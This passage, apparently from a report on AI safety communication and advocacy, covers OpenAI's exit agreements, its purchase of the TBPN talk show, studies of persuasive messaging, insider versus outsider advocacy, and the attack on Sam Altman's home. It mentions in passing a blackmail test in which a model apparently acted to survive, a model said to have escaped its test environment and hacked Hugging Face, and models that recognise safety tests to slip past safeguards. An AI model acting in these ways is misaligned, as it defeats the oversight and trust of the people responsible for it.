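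Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. He called the clause a mistake and said he hadn't known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Leaked documents then showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, Gizmodo reports. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he read the clause.

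On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticise the company, from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from clauses they had already signed, unless OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered "a majority" of past employees, so some remained bound.

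After the release, at least one former employee could criticise OpenAI but still couldn't mention that there had ever been an agreement, and had to ask the company's human resources department for permission, which OpenAI gave. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes this case. Its title refers to a way some companies reveal secret government demands for customers' data. They post a sentence saying that they have never received such a demand, and delete it if one arrives. Similarly, former employees who never signed a secret agreement can say so, and outsiders can draw their own conclusions about those who stay quiet.

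In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to accept a brief accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic says it never made equity conditional on silence, though it used to put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default. It began removing them in 2024. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, then told a critic that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, even if the agreement forbade it. He also said, in replies collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic will keep honouring mutual agreements. Asked whether it had made staff sign secret ones, he wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered any. The critic complained that this didn't answer the question.

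Confidentiality is separate from non-disparagement. OpenAI's advert for the research communications manager lists keeping non-public information secret among the job's duties, and companies normally expect people to keep doing so after they leave. A former press officer could therefore be free to call OpenAI reckless but not to publish the test result that convinced them, which would probably be more useful to the public than their opinion.

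### OpenAI buys TBPN

In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a live technology talk show that streams for three hours every weekday. John Coogan and Jordi Hays present it, with a staff of eleven. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* reports about 70,000 viewers per episode across all platforms. That audience is small for a broadcaster, but it includes many people who run technology companies. In Semafor's *Is X downranking TBPN clips?* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the viewers the "real center of Silicon Valley".

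OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid for the talk show. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) puts the price in the "low hundreds of millions", citing earlier reports. At $200 million, OpenAI would have paid forty times the show's 2025 advertising revenue. It clearly wasn't buying the show for its income, since it then closed the advertising business, which the staff had expected to bring in more than $30 million in 2026.

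In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would run its own programming, choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions, and said that the purchase agreement protects this. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Lehane made a more practical argument, telling Semafor that the show would be more effective if people recognised it as independent.

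But TBPN reports to Lehane, who also runs OpenAI's efforts to influence governments and public opinion. Fidji Simo, the executive who announced the purchase, said she also wanted to use the team's talent for communications and marketing outside the show. The same people may therefore help promote a product and then discuss it on air as independent commentators. Closing the advertising business also made the show dependent on OpenAI for money. Simo didn't say who would enforce the promise of independence if OpenAI broke it.

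The Decoder calls the promises contradictory, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff. In its newsletter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*, OpenAI compared the deal to large conglomerates' past ownership of American television networks and to Bloomberg News, which belongs to a financial data company. Those newsrooms are a fair precedent for corporate ownership, but a daily technology show has to discuss OpenAI or its rivals in almost every episode, while a national network can cover many subjects that don't involve its owner.

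Coogan, one of the hosts, says that he has worked with Altman for more than a decade and that Altman funded his first company in 2013. Viewers could test the promise by watching how often OpenAI's critics appear on the show and how it covers the next story that embarrasses the company. OpenAI also gives money to news organisations, but an outside publisher can return the money.

### Whether to take a company post

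The strongest reason to take one of these jobs is access. Someone who works beside the safety researchers sees a result months before the public does and can argue for keeping an awkward table in the report. A writer who got the words "in a fictional company" into every headline about the blackmail test would have done more for public understanding than most of the articles correcting those headlines. Anthropic says its institute exists partly to "reduce information asymmetries" between the company and everyone else, and a good communicator could hold the company to that.

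Clear and candid writing makes a company look trustworthy whether or not it is. Readers can't see what the writer had to leave out, and the writer can't tell them while still employed there. After leaving, the writer may be free to give only an opinion.

A lot depends on whether the employee can change what the company discloses or only how it is worded. Applicants can ask for a recent example of a safety researcher or editor changing a public statement despite the product team's disagreement, and ask who made the final decision. They can also ask to see the exit agreement before accepting the job and check it for mutual non-disparagement clauses.

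Equity can also create a conflict of interest, even though OpenAI no longer threatens to take it away. A former communications manager who still owns shares will lose money if their criticism of the company persuades investors. Selling the shares, where the company allows it, removes that conflict and makes the criticism easier to believe.

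## Evidence that stories, videos and campaigns change opinion

Most people in these jobs, whether at a campaign group, a newsroom or a company, rely on a chain of events they rarely see. Someone reads an article or watches a video and comes to believe that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. The issue then has to matter more to them than competing issues. They also have to act on it, for example by writing to a legislator, and the legislator has to decide differently as a result.

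Randomised experiments support the first step, and one large experiment shows that news stories get people talking about a subject. The evidence for the later steps comes from polls and a few counts of emails, which can't separate the effect of communication from other influences.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about extinction, a second read five about present harms, a third read five about the benefits of AI, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines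 in the style of *The New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the group that read nothing. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
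|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI can cause catastrophe | 1–10 | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

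These experiments settle only part of the argument. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose a topic, even though a reader can worry about two things at once.

### Longer warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether humans might lose control of AI didn't clearly change. This suggests that such articles may not explain that risk well, although a sample of 97 could easily miss a modest shift.

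These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group. The result on safety testing is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, though they kept the question about society the same. The participants were unusually attentive. They earned $16.50 each, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

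The main part of the study randomly assigned another 718 people to read neutral articles that described AI either in human-like terms ("how they think and make the decisions they do") or in plainer ones. The language made little or no difference to their opinions. Cutting "the model wanted to survive" from a press summary makes it more accurate, but probably won't change how worried readers are.

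In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

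This is weak evidence of how a talk affects an ordinary audience. Few people start at 50 percent, and the median AI researcher who answered a similar question in 2023 said 5 percent. The speaker co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because the talk didn't impress them.

Responses varied with how much people already knew. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Field also gave AI experts safety articles to read and found only a slight, inconclusive shift towards concern. The groups are tiny, but it makes sense that arguments have the most effect on people who haven't heard them before. If so, a video for people new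 to the subject may change more minds than another essay for AI researchers.

Supporters of AI can use the same methods. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI.

### Jobs and children, or extinction

Changing someone's belief may take a different message from giving them a reason to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people. Each person completed 15 rounds, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

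Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect with a danger that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected the public, but reply that many viewers at the time remembered the Second World War. Their explanation may be right, but they offered it after the fact, and it can't be checked with the message test.

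The method only ranks messages against one another, so a message about extinction can persuade people and still rank below one about jobs. This result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines change beliefs. Three messages per theme is also very few. The mental health theme did badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist.

A more serious problem for campaigners is that the winning theme may not lead to much political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. Even if people do act, they may get a law about jobs that does nothing about loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at organisations that want stronger AI policy, expect everyday worries to create demand for wider safeguards, but their test didn't measure whether concern spreads from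 one problem to another.

One option is to combine present harms and future catastrophe in the same message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated messages moment by moment in July and August. Men and women on both sides of politics responded well to a story that began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children. It then moved to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and ended with future catastrophe. This order seems sensible for a speech, but focus groups can't show how much it mattered, as a randomised test could.

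### News stories and public discussion

The effect of news is hard to measure because outlets write about subjects that people are already discussing. King, Schneer and White (2017) addressed this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* by recruiting 48 American news outlets, many of them small, that agreed to publish stories on particular policy subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Because the dates were random, some other event was unlikely to have caused a rise in discussion after publication.

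Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 more posts about the broad policy area than they otherwise would have. This equals about 62.7 percent of one normal day's posts on the subject. Spread over seven days, the increase was about 9 percent a day, which is large for a handful of stories in small outlets.

This is encouraging for a reporter at a small newsletter, and it gives donors some reason to fund small outlets as well as famous broadcasters. But King and colleagues had several outlets cover the same subject together, and one freelancer's article would presumably do less. They ran the experiment between 2014 and 2016, long before most people had used a chatbot. And people who post about a subject may be repeating what they already thought.

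### Many people worry, but few vote on it

In a national poll before the November 2026 elections, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control, according to Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

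Campaigners may have contributed to that rise, but many other things may have too. More people had used the products, and AI executives had warned of job losses and other dangers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks those warnings reinforced the public's anxiety (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Voters rank AI low among the issues that matter to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44 percent of voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues. The share was 54 percent among Democratic supporters and 34 percent among Republican supporters. Mills reports that after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said only 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. The economy was the top issue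 for about four in ten voters and the state of democracy for about three in ten, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

The 44 percent and the 1 percent can both be accurate. A voter can rate all 16 of Pew's issues very important without choosing among them. A question about what drove the vote records only the main concern, so someone who cares about AI third most isn't counted under AI. Between these two figures, about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for the cost of living (National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*).

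Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful one. The Associated Press poll let people say that the pace was about right, and 27 percent did. Some of them might well have chosen "careful" in the Fox poll. In a 2023 poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they didn't have to choose between the three. In a 2025 Seismic foundation survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to Trippenbach and colleagues.

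People's worries are also easy to misread. In November 2026, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, so the votes partly reflected views of AI in general. But CBS's earlier polling had linked the opposition to worries about the environment and resources. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. A vote against a data centre because of electricity bills doesn't show what the voter thinks about safety tests.

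Opinion like this is of limited use to a campaigner. A legislator who supports an AI safety bill probably won't anger many voters, but has little reason to put it ahead of a bill on living costs.

### From opinion to action

The clearest count still comes from the Siliconversations video, which led to about one email to a representative for every 40 views. That rate is impressive, but nobody knows how many senders would have written anyway, or whether any representative changed their mind.

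These studies provide very little evidence about whether people act, and none of them counted letters or phone calls. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't include the results. Participants in the message test said what would move them to act, but people often overestimate what they will do.

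Search records show what people did, not just what they said. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and an international safety summit, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots. This fits their view that people respond to harm they can picture. But it is only one episode, and searching for regulation is a much smaller act than lobbying for it.

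A campaign group could learn a lot more for little money by splitting its mailing list at random, sending half a message about jobs and half a message about extinction, and counting how many people in each half email their representative through the group's website. Three months later, it could repeat the request without either message to see whether one half was still more willing to act. The results would measure behaviour, but they wouldn't apply to everyone, because the people on the list already care about AI.

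People who take a message seriously can also act against its aim. Yudkowsky has argued for many years that people should slow AI down, and Sam Altman has said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) gives this as the best-known case of a message about AI backfiring. A warning that AI will be enormously powerful can sound like a reason to build it first. A poll in those years would have counted Altman as someone who took the issue seriously, but would not have shown that he responded by helping to start an AI company.

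### Why an experiment can't measure a career

Nobody has shown that the changes in these studies last. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, Hou's readers and the Harvard audience all answered soon after reading or listening, and the figures for the news experiment cover one week. The changes could fade within days, or grow if people keep hearing the same warning from different sources, which is how most people learn about an issue.

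A made-up example shows how much it matters whether changes in opinion last. Suppose an article reaches 100,000 people and makes 5 percent of them more worried about AI, and a fifth of those are still more worried a year later. If one in 50 of the remaining 1,000 people writes to a legislator, the article has produced 20 letters. If only a twentieth are still more worried after a year, it has produced five. The experiments provide a little evidence for the 5 percent figure and almost none for the others.

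Researchers can also make sure that everyone in a group reads the message, while a video maker reaches only the people who choose to watch, and those who click on a video about extinction may already worry about it. Outside an experiment, viewers also see adverts and speeches that argue the opposite.

The biggest difference is that Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read headlines with people who read none. If one AI reporter changed career, the public would still read articles by all the others, and another reporter might well break the same story a week later. No survey experiment measures the first reporter's own contribution, which is whatever would have been missing or worse without them.

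The average effect on the public may greatly underestimate the influence of a reporter whose few readers include someone drafting a bill. Researchers have run separate experiments on legislators to test whether they respond to advocates.

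## How insider and outsider advocacy gain influence

Insiders try to gain influence by being useful to officials. Outsiders try to make voters care about the issue, because an official may listen to an advocate who has thousands of angry voters behind them.

Whether to work in private or in public is a separate choice from how much to ask for, though the two are easy to confuse. ControlAI's advisers meet legislators in private, as insiders do, but they ask for a ban on superintelligence. A group that gets voters to phone a governor about a modest reporting rule uses outsider methods to make a small request. Still, people who work in private usually ask for less, partly because of how they gain access.

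### How an insider earns a hearing

Suppose an official in a technology ministry has two weeks to prepare the minister for an international summit. An experienced insider who worries about loss of control would be more likely to spend the first meeting asking what the official is struggling with than explaining that danger. The next morning the insider sends one page on the official's problem, even if it concerns copyright, and perhaps introduces the official to a researcher who knows more. Some months later the official has a question about dangerous AI capabilities and phones the insider. By then they trust each other, and the insider can speak more frankly.

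Insiders often ask for small changes, such as one more question on a form that AI companies fill in, or a sentence about whistleblowers in a draft. Similar wording in another government document helps, because an official can then adopt the change with little political risk.

This approach takes patience, which is hard for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. How blunt an advocate can be depends partly on the institution. A parliament has hundreds of members, so an advocate who annoys one can try another. In a minister's private office, three or four people may handle AI, and they talk to one another, so one bad meeting could end access to the whole office. The right person to approach also varies by country. Much of France's AI law comes from the European Union, so an adviser to a French minister may have more influence over AI policy than most members of the national parliament.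 In California, campaigners couldn't have passed SB 53 without a state senator to write and carry it.

Some insiders work at frontier AI companies. According to Transformer, safety researchers there have persuaded their employers to set aside a lot of computing power for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Insiders give up some freedom to speak in exchange for access. An official who sees a private doubt repeated in a newspaper won't share another one, so insiders rarely criticise the people they advise. They may also choose not to mention extinction for months, because getting the next meeting depends on how the last one went.

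### How an outsider builds pressure

Outsiders need a demand simple enough for a placard, such as "Pause AI", rather than one that needs a long explanation, such as "align AI". They then find people who agree and ask them to act, for example by phoning a legislator or joining a protest. Politicians learn about these supporters through press coverage. If enough people take part, a politician who already wanted to regulate AI can cite public support when industry lobbyists object, and a company that ignored a polite letter may accept outside testing to repair its reputation.

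Outsiders can tell anyone that they think AI might kill everybody, because they have no private access to lose. But they depend on attention, so they may be tempted to leave out the qualifications that make a warning accurate. They also need allies, some of whom will have different complaints about AI.

Advocates find it hard to get attention. In March 2026, protesters held a rally called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One demand was that chief executives commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does too. The condition is sensible because a company that stopped alone would fall behind, but it is hard to turn into a slogan.

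Public campaigns can also take longer than campaigners think they have. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds hope in the British campaign against slavery, which changed many people's minds quickly. But the law banning the slave trade came 20 years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, and full abolition took about three more decades. Campaigners who expect superhuman AI by 2030 would need to win much faster.

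### How each side counts success, and how it fails

Insiders who count how many of their recommendations appear in official documents may overestimate their influence, because officials tend to adopt wording they were already comfortable with. A long list of adopted sentences could mean that the insider changed the policy, or only that they correctly predicted it.

Outsiders count press mentions, views and emails, which are easier to show to a donor but are no better evidence that anyone changed a vote. A campaign group that can't meet every legislator on its list could get some evidence of whether its briefings work by choosing at random whom to brief first, then comparing the votes of legislators it has briefed with those of legislators it hasn't yet met. Few groups would want to leave a meeting with an important committee chair to chance, but they could choose at random among less important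 legislators.

The insider's typical failure is to become too agreeable. A person who depends on a minister's goodwill may drop one awkward subject after another until the minister hears nothing unwelcome. To outsiders, this looks like patient, successful work. A foolish claim in a private memo can also mislead an official for a year, whereas critics would point it out within hours if a campaigner made it on television. It can damage the reputation of other safety groups too, without their ever learning why the official stopped answering their emails. Insiders can reduce this risk by writing out their reasoning and having an expert with no stake in the relationship check it before they send it.

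Insiders' victories can be fragile too. President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and his successor rescinded it. An insider whose contacts all belong to one administration may also have to start again after an election, while public opinion carries over from one administration to the next.

Outsiders risk being ignored, as most small protests are, or quickly discredited. For example, the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, to direct its public engagement. Clips then surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. According to Transformer, the center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

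### The case for going public

Holly Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US, wants ordinary people to put pressure on the whole industry. Felix de Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that a pause is already popular with Americans and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action. He also thinks the AI safety field trusts AI companies too readily. He says some people in the field divide the companies into good and bad ones, even though all the companies are in the same race.

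Campaigners for a pause have several further reasons to work in public. Safety groups have few ways to make a company act against its wishes, whereas voters can threaten a politician's job. Public campaigns can use people who would never have become AI researchers, so they don't have to take staff from research. They can also shift the burden of proof from critics, who at present have to show that a new model is dangerous before anyone will stop it, to the company, which would have to show that it is safe. Finally, taking a job at an AI company may confuse the public, since most people don't expect a safety expert to help build a machine that the expert thinks could kill everyone.

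The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks the AI safety field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects such a movement to take up so many other causes that it stops campaigning on extinction risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replies that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He thinks that if safety advocates stay away, their concerns will be left out.

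McCoy is probably right that politicians won't wait for the experts to finish. But Leicht's worry fits the message tests, in which messages about jobs did best and messages about extinction did worst. A movement that grows by talking about jobs will attract members who want laws about jobs. Its leaders might persuade them to care about loss of control too, but nobody has yet shown that this works on a large scale.

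Public campaigns could also make AI safety a partisan issue. If a president adopted "Pause AI" as a slogan, many of the other party's voters would probably turn against it the same day. De Simone has seen this happen to climate change in the United States and says campaigners must avoid it "at all costs". But staying quiet might not prevent it, because politicians and the industry are already campaigning on AI.

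### Working with people who can catch mistakes

Advocates also argue about which kind of work helps a person think honestly. Buck Shlegeris's *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* defines a "moderate" as someone who looks for cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt, and a "radical" as someone who campaigns for costly restrictions. Shlegeris is a moderate himself and works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit outside the companies.

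Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff, who know the technology well, notice when he is bluffing, and tell him which part of an argument is weak. He makes specific requests, so he can see whether anyone acts on them, and he expects to change his own mind in some of these conversations. Radicals mostly address people who know little about AI and have little time for it. In his experience, radicals therefore spend their time thinking about what will grab attention, and some become careless with facts and repeat slogans.

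He acknowledges the objection that moderates can become too friendly with the companies. Friendship may affect judgement more than it seems to, because it is hard to believe that someone is doing terrible harm after years of friendly meetings with them. An expert audience can also share a mistake. Staff at an AI company will catch a false claim about how it trains its models, but they have all decided that working there is acceptable, so they may be worse at spotting a weak argument for working there.

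Some public work also requires care. The Midas Project can embarrass a company for weakening its safety policy only if it has read both versions of the policy closely, because the company will seize on any error. Shlegeris's point applies more to campaigns that rely on a slogan than to this kind of detailed criticism.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris with a different criticism, asking how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that he thinks look absurd in retrospect, such as a 2021 estimate that put the median date for human-level AI at 2050. He argued that people who want to fit in choose beliefs that sound reasonable, but that sounding reasonable doesn't make a belief true. Other readers corrected a detail he gave about a second forecast, and he accepted the correction.

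One of them also pointed out that Yudkowsky was criticising moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris had defended moderate methods. A person can think extinction is quite likely and still work on a cheap safeguard, perhaps because nobody will pay for an expensive one. Yudkowsky's supporters doubt that people can keep their beliefs and methods separate for long. Shlegeris says his argument isn't a strong reason to think moderates have the right overall strategy.

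### Whether small safeguards add up

Much of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders is about whether safeguards fail independently. Insiders who win small reforms, such as an audit rule one year and whistleblower protection the next, expect each new safeguard to catch some of what the others miss. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their failures are independent, only one dangerous model in a thousand will get past all three.

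The combined risk is higher if the failures are linked. A model that can recognise a safety test might get past all three safeguards in the same way, which would keep its chance of getting past them all close to one in ten. Outsiders who demand a halt tend to expect linked failures, so they think a fourth safeguard would add very little and the months an insider spends on it are mostly wasted.

Both views may hold for different safeguards. An audit, a liability law and a limit on what companies may release fail for different political and legal reasons, so they may well fail separately. Two programs that look for signs of deception in the same model are more likely to fail together. An advocate who thinks most current safety measures are likely to fail together has good reason to prefer public campaigning, even if insiders are getting results.

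### The accusation that insiders lie

In 2023 Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe accused many people in AI safety of lying for personal gain. They had talked to people who thought that, in a saner world, all progress towards human-level AI would stop. In public these people endorsed "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and kept quiet about stopping for fear of losing influence. Leahy and Gabe argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive.

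They also said that, because of this silence, politicians they asked to support a halt told them that most AI safety experts disagreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme option.

Several readers thought the word "lying" was unfair. One compared the insiders to a campaigner who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but asks for $15 because that might pass. The campaigner is being honest as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another reader asked whether most people at these organisations wanted to stop, because if they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were treating an ordinary disagreement as a secret.

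At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that employment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The senator's mention of jobs partly excuses Altman's first answer. His second is harder to excuse, because the question was direct and his answer was much vaguer than his written statement.

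The minimum wage comparison seems right about what an advocate may ask for. An insider who wants a pause can honestly spend the year pushing for incident reporting. But when an official asks how bad things could get, the insider should give their real estimate, including the chance of extinction if they think there is one. They will lose some meetings by doing so, but an official who later learns that an adviser hid their main worry may never trust that adviser again.

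None of the replies really answers the complaint about numbers. Even if nobody lies, when 50 experts privately favour a halt and only two say so, an official will reasonably conclude that few experts want one, and the next person to call for one will look more eccentric than they are. Insiders could solve much of this by publicly stating their overall view once and then returning to the small request. Anthropic's later retreat from its commitment on catastrophically harmful AI suggests that Leahy and Gabe had some reason to doubt how long voluntary policies would last.

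### The radical flank effect

When one group in a movement makes more extreme demands or uses more disruptive methods than the rest, support for the moderate groups may rise or fall. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. It can help moderates because a request for safety audits sounds mild next to a demand to close the company, and because a company under pressure may prefer to negotiate with moderate critics. It can hurt them if the public blames the whole movement for what one group did.

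Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI activism for the research group Social Change Lab, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. Most of the public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that it had failed. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits the protests with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, and says more moderate groups then won real policy changes. But energy bills in Britain rose steeply around the same time, which would have made people think about insulation anyway.

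Rogers also warned that violence can tarnish a whole movement. Whether moderates gain or lose probably depends partly on whether people can tell them apart from radicals. This is a problem for AI campaigners because, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, two of the best-known groups have similar names. A voter who has heard of only one protest group, called something like "Pause AI", can't recognize that one group is more moderate than the other.

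Which groups count as radical can also depend on who is judging. PauseAI looks cautious to people who favour civil disobedience because it bans illegal activity, but a lobbyist asking for incident reports would see it as the radical flank because it wants to halt the whole industry.

### The threat against OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

In November 2025, a threat, reportedly from a senior member of Stop AI, closed OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence afterwards. According to Transformer, Leicht has warned that a popular movement puts "reasonable AI safety organisations" at risk of being associated with "crackpot protesters", and the threat was the sort of event he had in mind.

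A worse incident followed early on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police later arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, and nobody was hurt. The authorities allege that he attacked the house, then tried to break the office doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside, as Gold (2026) reports in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*. They say he was carrying more incendiary material and a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors.

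He faces federal charges as well as state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer first called the case "a property crime, at best". At a July hearing, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

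The man had written about the danger of extinction from AI and had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. It says he posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, and that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is normal after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

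Goldman reports that PauseAI and Stop AI both said he had never been a member. That may be accurate, but anyone can join an open chat server, and some commentators still called him a PauseAI activist. A group that runs such a server should expect the public to read its archive one day.

Other organisations condemned the attack too. The same day, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The following Monday, after authorities filed charges, OpenAI said it welcomed good-faith debate but that democracy had no room for violence against anyone, whichever side they were on.

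The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Her remark applies to everyone who warns the public about extinction, because a listener may decide that violence is justified if everyone's life is at stake. PauseAI argues instead that frightened people look for something to do, and that an organised movement gives them peaceful options and someone to urge restraint. Transformer adds that decades of dire warnings about climate change haven't produced the violence against oil executives that one might expect.

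One attack can't settle this. The accused man had access to a peaceful group for two years and received a warning from it, so the group's existence wasn't enough. But he seems never to have taken part in its campaigns, and his lawyer blames an illness. Communicators can at least separate the size of the danger from what they ask people to do about it. A speaker can say that AI might kill everyone and ask the audience to write to a senator. Sherman's remark about burning down the labs, by contrast, described arson as a proper response.

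The attack's effect on public opinion is also unclear. People who work on AI safety condemned it quickly, but Transformer found social media users joking about it and asking how to contribute to bail. Those comments show that some people intensely dislike AI executives, but not how common the feeling is or whether the attack changed support for moderate safety groups. Measuring a change in support would require polls that asked the same questions about those groups before and after 10 April.

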